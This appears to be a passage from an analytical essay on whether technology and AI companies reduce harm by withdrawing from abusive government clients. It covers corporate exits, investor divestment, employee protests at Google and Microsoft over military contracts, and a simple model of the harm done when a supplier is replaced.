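Sandvine, a Canadian company, sold equipment that inspects internet traffic. Network operators can use it to manage congestion, and governments can use it to block websites or watch their critics. In 2020, Sandvine canceled its contract in Belarus after reports that Belarus had used the equipment to block websites during a disputed election, but it continued to do business with other authoritarian governments.

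Sandvine responded more to pressure from the US government than to its critics. In February 2024, the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, because Sandvine had supplied Egypt with tools for mass monitoring and censorship. In September, Sandvine said it would leave 56 countries it considered undemocratic. It had already left 32 and was leaving the other 24. The department removed it from the list in October.

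This withdrawal covered more countries than any of the others, and it happened in large part because of a government that could threaten the company's survival. But the machines a supplier has already installed stay in place after it leaves. They should gradually become less useful without updates, and a censor can look for another supplier while they still work.

#### Capgemini's American subsidiary

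In December 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded a contract to a subsidiary of the French technology company Capgemini. The Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that investigates large companies, reported that the subsidiary would provide "nationwide skip tracing services", with an initial payment of $4.8 million. Skip tracing means finding people who have moved or gone into hiding. According to Techzine, the work involved data analysis and private investigators.

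The contract drew public criticism in France, including from the government, during a crackdown in Minnesota in which immigration officers shot and killed two US citizens. On February 1, 2026, Capgemini said it would immediately begin selling the subsidiary, Capgemini Government Solutions. It said US rules for federal contractors kept it from exercising appropriate control over parts of the business (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, said he had only recently learned of the ICE contract.

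This explanation may well be true, since the United States limits what foreign owners can know about sensitive federal work. But Capgemini had chosen to own a business it could not supervise, and the rules were already a problem before February. Techzine notes that the company's press release did not mention the ICE contract.

The subsidiary brought in only 0.4 percent of Capgemini's estimated revenue for 2025, so the decision to sell it cost the company little. Selling the subsidiary also does not cancel its contract with ICE. Unless the terms of the sale exclude the work, a new owner can keep finding people for ICE, perhaps with fewer doubts.

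### What became of the people affected

The table compares the cases on the questions that matter most to the people whom the company meant to protect.

| Case | What the company withdrew | Who took over | What changed for the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaroid | All business with South Africa | Unclear | Pass laws continued for nine years |
| Telenor | Its whole Myanmar business, by sale | M1 and a partner close to the junta | The network kept running; the new owners got the data and interception equipment |
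| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft | Some or all sales of facial recognition to police | Specialist suppliers | Police could still get the technology |
| Microsoft and AnyVision | A minority shareholding | Other investors | No known change |
| Sandvine | Business in 56 countries | Unclear | Unknown; installed equipment could outlast the exit |
| Capgemini | A US subsidiary, by a planned sale | Whoever buys it | A sale alone would not end the tracing |

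None of these cases offers good evidence that a company's departure by itself ended an abuse. They are also a poor test of whether a departure can, because in most of them nobody measured the abuse before and after. The companies that left South Africa may also have contributed to a collective pressure that can't be seen by studying any single exit.

Telenor's and Capgemini's planned or completed sales of whole businesses deserve particular suspicion, because a seller hands over the staff, records and contracts that made the abuse possible.

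### What divestment by investors has achieved

*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and C. Paul Wazzan, 1999) is the best-known study of the South African boycott's financial effects. It examined how share prices reacted to new sanctions laws, pension funds' decisions to divest and companies' announcements that they were leaving. If the boycott had hurt companies with South African operations, their shares should have fallen when investors learned of more pressure. The study found little discernible effect on those companies or on South Africa's own financial markets.

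A likely explanation is that other investors were willing to buy the shares. A company loses no money when one shareholder sells to another, unless so many sell that new capital becomes more expensive. Other economists who studied the companies that left disagree about whether announcing a departure raised or lowered a company's share price.

Share prices are only one measure, however. A university that sold its shares might hope to embarrass a company's directors or encourage Congress to pass sanctions, as Congress did in 1986. The study's results don't rule out those effects. Banks had more direct power than shareholders, because a borrower has to replace a loan that a bank won't renew, while a company can ignore the sale of its existing shares. In 1985, Chase Manhattan and other foreign banks refused to renew short-term loans to South African borrowers, and the country soon suspended repayment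 of much of its foreign debt.

Recent exclusions of surveillance suppliers seem closer to the share sales than to the refused loans. In October 2024, the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand disclosed that it had sold its shares in Palantir, worth about $24 million, because it was concerned that the company's work for Israel could contribute to violations of international law. Palantir was then worth roughly $100 billion, and its share price more than tripled over the next year.

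Palantir's share price rose after Storebrand sold, which would have disappointed anyone who hoped the sale would put financial pressure on the company. The rise doesn't show that Storebrand was wrong to sell, because investors were enthusiastic about AI companies, and a fund may reasonably refuse to profit from work it considers abusive.

### How often companies really leave

Polaroid, Telenor and the others are a poor sample because they are famous. Journalists and campaigners pay attention to a company when a scandal breaks or it makes a dramatic announcement. If a developer quietly declined to bid for a police contract, or a ministry quietly stopped an abuse after a supplier's complaint, outsiders would probably never hear of it. The sample also omits companies that ignored an abuse and escaped notice. Several of the best-known departures, including Polaroid's and Capgemini's, cost the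 company little, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do with a tenth of its revenue at stake.

The withdrawal of Western companies from Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is more useful here, because researchers could start from a list of companies with Russian subsidiaries instead of a list of those that had made the news. *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia* (2022), by Simon Evenett and Niccolò Pisani, identified 1,404 EU and G7 companies with subsidiaries there. By late November 2022, about 8.5 percent had divested at least one Russian subsidiary.

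A research team at Yale, by contrast, listed more than 1,000 companies that had curtailed their operations in Russia. Its count was higher in large part because it included companies that had suspended sales, stopped new investment or promised to leave, while Evenett and Pisani counted completed divestments. A suspension can still matter, since a closed factory pays little tax, but announcements are a poor guide to how many companies have left.

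Some companies preferred to stay, and others could not leave on acceptable terms. A seller needed the Russian government's approval and a buyer who was not under sanctions. Russia also required sellers to accept a discount and pay an exit charge. By October 2024, the minimum discount was 60 percent of the business's market value, and the charge was 35 percent. Companies that waited could lose control of their businesses. In July 2023, the government took over the Russian subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg, which both companies had been planning to sell.

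These figures do not apply directly to AI. Most of the companies sold consumer or industrial goods, and a government can seize a brewer's buildings, whereas an AI developer can close a cloud account from another country. The closest parallel is a developer that has local offices, staff or data centers, or that has delivered its model's weights to the client. That developer may also have to leave on terms set by the state.

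## Do employee campaigns change what companies sell to governments?

Polaroid's workers discovered how South Africa was using the company's products before its managers admitted it, but Polaroid took another seven years to leave the country. Employees of AI companies have had similarly mixed results. Their clearest victory over a military contract, at Google in 2018, also led the company to ban weapons work, but it dropped the ban in 2025.

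### How employees put pressure on a company

Employees have the most power when the company can't easily replace them. If the few people who know how to train its best model threaten to leave, the chief executive has to weigh losing them against keeping the contract. The same threat from a hundred engineers matters much less if the company already wanted to lay them off.

Employees can also report what they see at work, as when a support engineer takes a strange request from a police force to a manager, a regulator or a journalist. Publicity can then embarrass the company in front of customers and recruits. Staff can also refuse particular tasks. At Microsoft, organizers said more than 200 people had pledged not to handle support requests from the Israeli military (Alvarez, 2025, *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military*). Such a refusal slows the client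 only if nobody else can do the work. A union can organize these efforts and defend members whom the company punishes.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organization (exit) and staying to complain (voice). Managers listen more carefully to a critic who might leave. But once the critic leaves, managers no longer face that threat, and the organization loses someone who might have objected to its next decision.

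Suppose 12 people maintain a model's safety filters and 3 of them object to loosening the filters for an army. If those 3 resign, the other 9 can loosen them with less argument. The company may then hire replacements who already know about the army contract and don't mind it, so the next request may draw no objections.

Staying in a job to change policy from within can also fail. Hirschman discussed US officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts in the hope of moderating it. Their colleagues could get used to their doubts and discount them, since an official who will never resign is easy to overrule.

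### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, used machine learning to analyze drone footage. Many Google employees learned from the press that their company was working on it, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. In a 2018 open letter, employees wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About 4,000 people signed and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

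Google gave the employees part of what they wanted. In June 2018, it said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October, it dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

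The campaign therefore affected two contracts. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and Palantir's Maven Smart System, which later ran Claude, grew out of the same program.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, helped announce the update. He later told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. He also said "Nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its risks.

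Hassabis's first point is a serious reason to change a policy, but his second is hard to accept. The 2025 text no longer lists uses that Google would refuse whatever their benefits, as the 2018 text did.

### The Nimbus protests

Employees had much less success against Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract that Google shares with Amazon. In 2021, more than 90 Google workers and 300 Amazon workers signed a letter asking their companies to withdraw. In April 2024, members of the No Tech for Apartheid campaign held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google fired 28 people within days and more the following week, and organizers put the total at about 50. Google said everyone it fired had helped disrupt its offices, while organizers said some had only been bystanders.

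Google has said that Nimbus is not meant for secret military work on weapons or intelligence. However, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that leaked training materials from 2022 showed that Google's face detection and object tracking tools were available to Israel's defense ministry. The materials don't prove that the ministry used the tools, but they make Google's description hard to rely on.

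The contracts may partly explain why one campaign won and the other lost. Maven was coming up for renewal, so Google could leave by letting the contract expire. Nimbus was already running, reportedly on terms that bar Google from denying service to particular government bodies.

### The attempt to stop the 2026 Pentagon agreement

The best account of Google's next internal dispute is by Alex Turner, then a DeepMind researcher, whose side lost. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a campaign that began after immigration officers killed two people in Minnesota in January 2026. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved and emailed Hassabis, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and the head of its cloud division. None of them replied. Turner describes private conversations only in outline, so outsiders cannot check those parts.

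Turner thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but might care if one very senior person did. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who helped lead its work on the Gemini models, had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis.

After the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in late February, Turner shifted focus to keeping Google from accepting an "any lawful use" term. Turner posted a call to support Anthropic in an internal discussion channel and privately contacted the colleagues who reacted with a heart. About 250 people soon signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal without red lines.

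Dean publicly signed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. *The New York Times* reported in March that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about Google. They remembered that Google had abandoned Maven and worried that it might sign a contract and back out again. The campaign may therefore have made the Pentagon hesitate, though it could also have given Google's leaders a reason to prove they were reliable.

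Turner also sent Hassabis the proposed contract framework, with its limits on targeting and profiling. Hassabis asked that two senior policy employees evaluate it. They referred Turner to their staff, who said a response would take months. Turner never received an evaluation.

In April, more than 600 employees asked Google CEO Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work. IBTimes UK reported that about 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the request openly. Google signed the agreement anyway. It never announced the agreement internally, and Turner learned about it from a group chat.

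The agreement says the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans without suitable human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, considered the agreement weaker than OpenAI's. Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

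Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, but this is a guess, since outsiders do not know what Dean told Pichai. Turner concedes the Pentagon would have rejected the framework, but argues that Google could then have declined the deal. Dean left Google in August to start a company with three colleagues, and no public evidence connects the departure to the Pentagon.

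Google's internal checks sometimes worked. In February, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg News saw records showing that an ethics review had preceded the decision. Reviewers have much less to judge when a contract allows any lawful purpose than when the purpose is as clear as it was for the drone swarms.

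### The resignations at DeepMind

Turner resigned after the agreement. In June, a Google director also quit over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, followed in October.

Liguori had worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She told Breese that Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language.

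Liguori stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and vacation time, and formally resigned on October 20, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She still saw value in fighting from inside the company, but said she had reached "a level of disgust" that made staying impossible.

Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate for military and classified work, and that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI. Google replied that it reviews public sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles and acceptable use policy. It also said that employees can raise concerns through safe channels and that it forbids retaliation, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's report. Liguori said that people at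 Google were afraid to speak.

These departures in 2026 came after Google had signed the deal, too late to pressure the company not to sign. In 2018, employees resigned while Google was still deciding what to do about Maven. Those who left in 2026 can now criticize Google more freely, but they can no longer sign internal petitions or question managers about future contracts.

Hassabis has argued for staying, telling a biographer that an executive who earns trust has a say when a safety issue arises. Turner replies that this influence produced no binding limits in the Pentagon agreement. That is good evidence about one contract, but not about what Hassabis may have prevented elsewhere.

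Some employees who stayed have tried to organize. In May, DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionize over military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). In November, Google agreed to let the Prospect union recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Even a recognized union would have limited power over military contracts, because British law requires employers to bargain only over pay, hours and vacation.

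### No Azure for Apartheid at Microsoft

The Microsoft campaign made broader demands than the company ever met. No Azure for Apartheid's *Microsoft* lists four:

- end all Azure contracts with Israel's military and government
- disclose all ties to Israel and submit them to an independent audit
- call for a ceasefire in Gaza
- protect employees and their freedom of speech

In October 2024, Hossam Nasr, one of the organizers, helped hold a vigil on Microsoft's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired him and Abdo Mohamed, a data scientist, over the vigil, according to Fortune (2025). In spring 2025, it fired three more people who had interrupted its fiftieth anniversary celebration and a speech by its chief executive (Value the Markets, *Microsoft reviewing Israeli military's use of its tech amid worker protests*).

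That August, protesters camped at Microsoft's headquarters and later occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft called the police and fired four workers over the sit-in. Smith said that breaking into and occupying offices went beyond protest, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Defends Firings Over Office Sit-In, Commissions Probe Into Israel Surveillance Allegations*. By late September, organizers counted more than 2,100 signatures on their internal petition.

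#### Who deserves credit for the cut-off?

Microsoft disabled services to Unit 8200 about a month after the sit-in. Nisreen Jaradat, a former employee, argues that without the protests the company would have continued "in silence". Anna Hattle, whom Microsoft fired after the August protests, points out that the company published the result of its first review on the same afternoon in May that workers delivered their petition.

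The order of events suggests that the press influenced Microsoft more than its employees did. Employees had been protesting for more than nine months before *The Guardian* and its partners published their investigation on August 6, and in that time Microsoft had conducted one review, which found no evidence of harm. Nine days after the story appeared, Microsoft hired Covington & Burling for a second investigation. The encampment and sit-in began after that, so they cannot have caused the second investigation, though they may have made its findings harder to ignore.

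Smith thanked the newspaper when he announced the decision and did not mention the protests. But Microsoft had an obvious reason not to credit people it had just fired. Smith did tell employees, "I know many of you care about this topic", and Microsoft later listed employees' concerns among those it had received in 2025. Alvarez, who clearly supports the campaign, writes that the company would not have acted without the journalists.

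The reporting was therefore probably necessary, and the protests probably helped. Some employees may also have contributed without protesting, by talking to the journalists or leaking documents.

### The outcomes compared

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon led to employee dissent, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and the company negotiated further limits on surveillance.

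| Campaign | Demand | Participants | Company response | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | Cancel the project; never build warfare technology | About 4,000 signers | Did not renew; banned some weapons and surveillance work | Google dropped the bans in 2025 |
| Google, Nimbus, 2021–2024 | End the contract | More than 90 signers at Google in 2021; about 50 people fired in 2024 | Kept the contract | No concession |
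| Microsoft, 2024–2025 | End all contracts with Israel's military and government | More than 2,100 signers | Cut some services to one unit; fired protesters | The cut-off had not been reversed by June 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Stronger limits on the Pentagon deal | Unknown | Added limits on surveillance | Too early to tell |
| Google, Pentagon, 2026 | Refuse classified work | About 1,000 signers | Signed the agreement | No concession |

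Campaigners asked for complete withdrawal in four of these five cases, but none of the companies ended its whole relationship with the government customer. Campaigners did better when the company could give up one contract, one unit's services or a few words of an agreement. Five famous cases are not enough to calculate a success rate.

### Why have campaigns achieved less at Google since 2018?

One explanation is that employees have become easier to replace. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told *Fortune* that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened workers' position, and that companies hope AI may replace engineers. Google has also extended its voluntary exit packages to five more countries since June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan*). A threat of mass resignation will put little pressure on a company that is already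 paying employees to leave.

The market for leading AI researchers is different. Pichai reportedly held several meetings to persuade Dean's group to stay. Employees as a whole may have lost leverage while a few gained it, as Turner's plan assumed. But there are not many of these researchers to ask, and they also have the most money and status to lose in a dispute.

Google has also made organizing harder. Laura Nolan said the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. A DeepMind researcher told *Fortune* that some colleagues had not heard of the 2026 letter because Google never discussed the deal. This may help explain why only about a quarter as many people signed it as in 2018, even though Google's workforce had roughly doubled.

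Military revenue has grown, but it explains less about companies' decisions on military work than it seems to. The five largest military and intelligence contracts awarded to big technology companies between 2019 and 2022 totaled more than $62 billion, according to a study cited by In These Times. But Maven was reportedly worth only about $9 million to Google at first, and the company's 2025 Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, is still tiny compared with its yearly revenue. Google probably cared more about future contracts and its standing with the government than about the immediate income.

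Politics also changed. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and competition with China have made military work more respectable in the technology industry, and Hassabis's argument about democratic values reflects this. A change of president can't fully explain the shift, because Donald Trump was also president during the Maven dispute.

Government pressure is the best explanation for Google's firmness in 2026. In 2018, the Pentagon was annoyed to lose Google's help but did not try to exclude the company from its supply chain. By April 2026, Google had seen what happened to Anthropic and was facing federal antitrust cases. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have left Google much more exposed. OpenAI's concession fits this explanation because the Pentagon agreed to the changes, so OpenAI did not have to defy it.

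### Do employees have any right to decide?

A few thousand unelected, well-paid Google engineers, many of them in California or London, could deny a tool to an army whose commanders answer to an elected government. They may not represent their colleagues either, since the Maven signers were under 5 percent of the workforce and the 2026 signers were about half of 1 percent. After the Nimbus sit-ins, Pichai told staff that the company was not a place to debate politics.

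This objection has some force. Signing a petition can be risky, so the other employees' silence doesn't show whether they support or oppose a contract. Turner's strategy is even more vulnerable to it, because it depended on one executive's power to damage the company by leaving. Critics would be alarmed if a chief scientist used that power to obtain a weapons contract.

However, employees who refuse to work on something themselves are not claiming authority over the army. Employees also have information a company needs for its human rights due diligence, as some Microsoft staff apparently had about Unit 8200. In a joint letter published by Access Now, a digital rights group, campaigners say that current and former workers were among those who had repeatedly warned Microsoft about its services to Israel.

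A company should treat information from employees differently from their opinions. If one engineer reports that a client is storing civilians' phone calls, the company should investigate, even if every other employee is happy with the contract. If 4,000 employees sign a petition against a contract but have no evidence of abuse, the company can learn about morale and perhaps about risks it has overlooked, but the petition doesn't settle whether the contract is wrong.

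Classified work weakens this defense of employee campaigns. Google's staff generally can't see how the Pentagon uses Gemini, so they have little evidence to report. They can still judge the agreement itself, including whether anyone at Google would learn of an abuse.

### Protection for employees who speak up

Until recently, Google could use its contracts to deter criticism even from former employees. Liguori had signed a non-disparagement clause that barred her from criticizing the company for life. She told Breese that she had been prepared for Google to fire her, but that a lawsuit from one of the world's most valuable companies was a different kind of risk. Such a clause can silence employees who resign in protest, so their campaign loses a critic inside the company and gains little in return.

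After she spoke out anyway and other researchers protested, Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Breese reports that an executive also told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticize the company. This is an achievement for the campaign, although it concerned speech about the contracts rather than the contracts themselves.

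Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who, in the public interest, disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime or a breach of a legal duty, and employers cannot remove that right by contract. Workers must meet stricter conditions to be protected when they go to a journalist than when they go to a regulator. An engineer who thinks a lawful contract is immoral may have no protection.

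American employees face a similar gap in legal protection. Federal labor law protects people who act together over their pay and working conditions, but employees who protest a customer's conduct have a weaker claim to that protection, and the constitutional right to free speech does not bind private employers. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

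A developer can fill part of this gap itself. It could promise not to punish good-faith reports about a client's human rights abuses, even where the client's conduct is legal, and exempt those reports from its confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. It could also let employees move off a military project without losing pay. For classified projects, it would need someone with a security clearance outside the sales team to receive complaints, because an employee who gives classified details to a newspaper may go to prison.

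## Does leaving reduce harm if another supplier takes over?

When Google employees objected to the company's Pentagon agreement in April 2026, a manager could have replied that the Pentagon would get AI from another supplier if Google withdrew.

Politicians have long defended arms sales in the same way. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the "inconsequence argument". After Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could buy it from the US.

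For an AI developer with an abusive state client, the replacement argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the developer leaves, the client will find another supplier.
2. The new supplier will be no better, so the abuse will be at least as bad.
3. Leaving therefore changes nothing for the victims, or makes things worse.

To establish the first premise, the developer has to know not only that rivals exist but also, as Christensen points out, what they can deliver, when, and at what price. A buyer normally picks a supplier for some advantage, so the seller should presume that its sale makes a difference until evidence shows otherwise. A police force that chose one AI model over four others presumably thought it was better or cheaper, though the model may just have come with the force's cloud account.

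The argument that another supplier would step in is also weaker when the people making it don't know what was supplied or how it was used. Britain licensed a company to sell Hong Kong unlimited amounts of crowd control equipment. Christensen argues that a government that doesn't know how much it has allowed companies to sell can't claim to know that the sales made no difference. A developer whose model runs on a classified network has the same problem, since it can't tell whether a rival's model would work as well for a use it has never seen.

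The second premise is sometimes too optimistic. When the French oil company Total decided to leave Myanmar after the coup, the Institute for Human Rights and Business expected another oil company to take over but thought it extremely unlikely to follow international standards on security and human rights (*Staying or Leaving Myanmar Part 2*, 2022). With AI, the replacement may also be a weaker tool. A worse transcription model might process fewer intercepted calls, which would reduce the harm, or make more errors that get the wrong people arrested.

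Even if both premises are true, leaving may still reduce harm, because the client may have to wait for the new supplier and some people may escape harm in the meantime.

### A simple calculation

Suppose a developer must either stay with an abusive client for T months or leave now. H is the harm the client does each month with the developer's model if nobody restrains it, and L is the share of that harm the developer can prevent by staying. The costs to the victims are:

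- **Staying:** (1 − L) × H × T
- **Leaving:** p × q × (T − g) × H + C

Here p is the chance that the client finds a replacement, g is the number of months it waits for one, and q is the harm done with the replacement, as a fraction of H. C is any harm that leaving itself causes, such as interrupting a hospital's translation service. The formula assumes that the client does no harm while it waits, and none at all if it never finds a replacement.

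As an illustration, suppose H is 100 units of harm a month, T is 24 months, L is 0.2, p and q are both 0.9, and C is 200 units. Staying then results in 1,920 units of harm. Leaving results in 1,658 units if the gap lasts six months, but 2,063 if it lasts one month.

The gap matters so much because monthly harm is otherwise almost the same whether the developer stays or leaves. The client does 80 units of harm a month if the developer stays, and an expected 81 once a replacement could be in place. With no gap, leaving would add 24 units of harm over 24 months, plus 200 from the exit itself. Each month of gap prevents 81 units, so leaving breaks even with a gap of about 2.8 months.

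Small changes in the other numbers can reverse the answer.

| Situation | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month gap | 1,920 | 1,658 |
| One-month gap | 1,920 | 2,063 |
| Six-month gap, but the replacement does 10% more harm than H | 1,920 | 1,982 |
| Six-month gap, but staying prevents 40% of the harm | 1,440 | 1,658 |

The formula puts wiretaps and killings in the same unit. It also treats the developer's influence as constant, though the client may listen less each year. It leaves out abuse that the client may continue by older methods during the gap, such as storing calls on its own servers. And the developer makes its own estimate of L, which may bias the answer toward staying.

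### How easily can a government replace an AI model?

The Pentagon easily found other willing suppliers. It already had deals with three of Anthropic's rivals (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025), and one of them, OpenAI, stepped in within hours. Smaller companies benefited too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes generals calling start-ups such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. For a client this rich, the probability p that another supplier takes over is close to 1.

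Other clients have fewer choices. A ministry under sanctions may find that no leading American developer will serve it. It can still run an open-weight model if it has the computers and engineers, and transcribing phone calls doesn't require the best model. Open weights therefore raise p most for simple, high-volume work, which includes a lot of surveillance.

The length of the gap is harder to predict. In March 2026, estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude ranged from minutes to 18 months, partly because people were timing different things. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining users takes much longer. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon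 Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A source said in The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven software. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, gave the highest estimate in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), saying that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

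The move went faster than Saunders feared. On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported.

However, a client can take months to switch suppliers without much of a gap in service. The Pentagon's switch took about seven months, but the gap was close to zero because it kept using Claude while it installed the replacements. The military used Claude to attack Iran less than 24 hours after Trump announced the ban, according to a post by the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy. Unit 8200 probably had little or no gap either, since it had reportedly moved its data before Microsoft cut it off.

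If the new supplier takes over without a gap, leaving causes 2,144 units of harm in the example. An orderly handover might also remove the 200 units of exit harm, reducing the total to 1,944, almost the same as staying. A developer that helps its client switch smoothly protects people who depend on the service, but loses the months of reduced harm that were the main benefit of leaving.

There is hardly any evidence on q, because nobody has published a measurement of the harm done with Claude and with its replacements. Air Force Times reported in March that people in the federal government widely considered Anthropic's models more capable than rivals. By September, Michael was saying that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. But he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so he had an obvious reason to praise the replacements.

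How a model is set up can matter as much as the model itself. One US official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's portal, which did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. So if a developer withdraws the engineers who do such integration work, its client's work may slow down even if a rival supplies an equally good model.

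### If a developer is easy to replace, can it do much good by staying?

A company that wants to keep an abusive client often argues that someone else would take the contract and that staying lets it improve the client's behavior. These arguments tend to undermine each other. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), a brief on US arms exports by a Washington research institute, observes that a supplier gains no meaningful leverage by selling weapons the buyer can easily get elsewhere.

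In the calculation, a p close to 1 and a short gap therefore usually go with a small L. If L is zero, staying results in 2,400 units of harm and leaving results in 2,144 even with no gap, so the developer should leave.

A developer can sometimes reduce harm without anyone threatening to end the contract. Its safety filters may block some abuses, and its staff may catch errors in a target list. An agency might tolerate these checks because they also prevent embarrassing mistakes. But a developer that gives this as a reason to stay should be able to name the checks and explain why the next supplier wouldn't have them.

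Buyers can generally switch AI suppliers more easily than weapons suppliers. Turkey bought a Russian air defense system in defiance of the United States, which expelled it from the F-35 fighter program. The Stimson Center notes that Turkey then kept pressing Washington for F-16s, because its bases, mechanics and spare parts were all built around American and NATO equipment. An AI model is also very hard to build, but it needs no spare parts, and a client can prepare to switch by running several models side by side.

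### Effects beyond one contract

Other clients may learn from a departure. If a developer publicly stops supplying one police force because it tracked journalists, a second force has reason to believe that the developer will enforce its usage policy. The second force might then behave better, or choose a supplier with no such policy.

Other suppliers' decisions matter even more. Suppose five rivals could replace the developer and each has an independent 40 percent chance of accepting the contract. The chance that at least one accepts is 92 percent. If three of the five commit to refusing, it falls to 64 percent. With p at 0.64 and the other numbers unchanged, leaving causes 1,525 units of harm even with a one-month gap, compared with 1,920 for staying.

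Real suppliers don't decide independently, though. Punishing one may frighten the rest into accepting the government's terms, and a new company can always enter the market. The Internet Governance Project concludes from the Anthropic dispute that a competitor can immediately undercut a company that limits how its models are used. It proposes laws that reward companies for keeping safety standards and protect them from retaliation. An executive that wants fewer limits is unlikely to support such laws, so they would probably require a legislature willing to oppose it.

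Governments that supply arms have sometimes coordinated. After Turkey attacked Kurdish groups in northern Syria, several EU countries suspended arms sales to it. This left Turkey with fewer alternatives to American weapons, since its forces needed equipment that worked with NATO systems. But the Stimson Center finds it unclear what influence the United States has gained from Turkey's dependence, because Turkey continued to act against American interests.

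When a careful supplier leaves, the client may lose the only company that was asking difficult questions. The remaining suppliers have all accepted the client's terms, and their staff may be less likely to notice abuse or object to it. This loss can outlast the contract because the departed company will have no say in the next one.

A withdrawal can also lead the client to depend less on any one supplier. The US arms embargo of 1975–1978 encouraged Turkey to build its own defense industry, and Turkey has since cut the foreign share of its equipment from 70 percent to 30 percent. After the dispute with Anthropic, Michael similarly said that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model. The next developer that refuses the Pentagon will probably have less effect than Anthropic did.

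### What economists have found about exit and voice

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, used a mathematical model to compare two ways of changing a polluting company. Shareholders can vote for it to become clean (voice), or people can sell its shares or boycott its products (exit). In their model, voting produces the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, while exit does so only if everybody cares a good deal.

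Suppose cleaning up costs a company 100 and prevents 150 of harm. If 10,000 people own equal stakes, each loses only 0.01 by voting yes. If a shareholder gives other people's welfare 1 percent of the weight they give their own, the net benefit of 50 is worth about 0.5 to them, so they vote yes.

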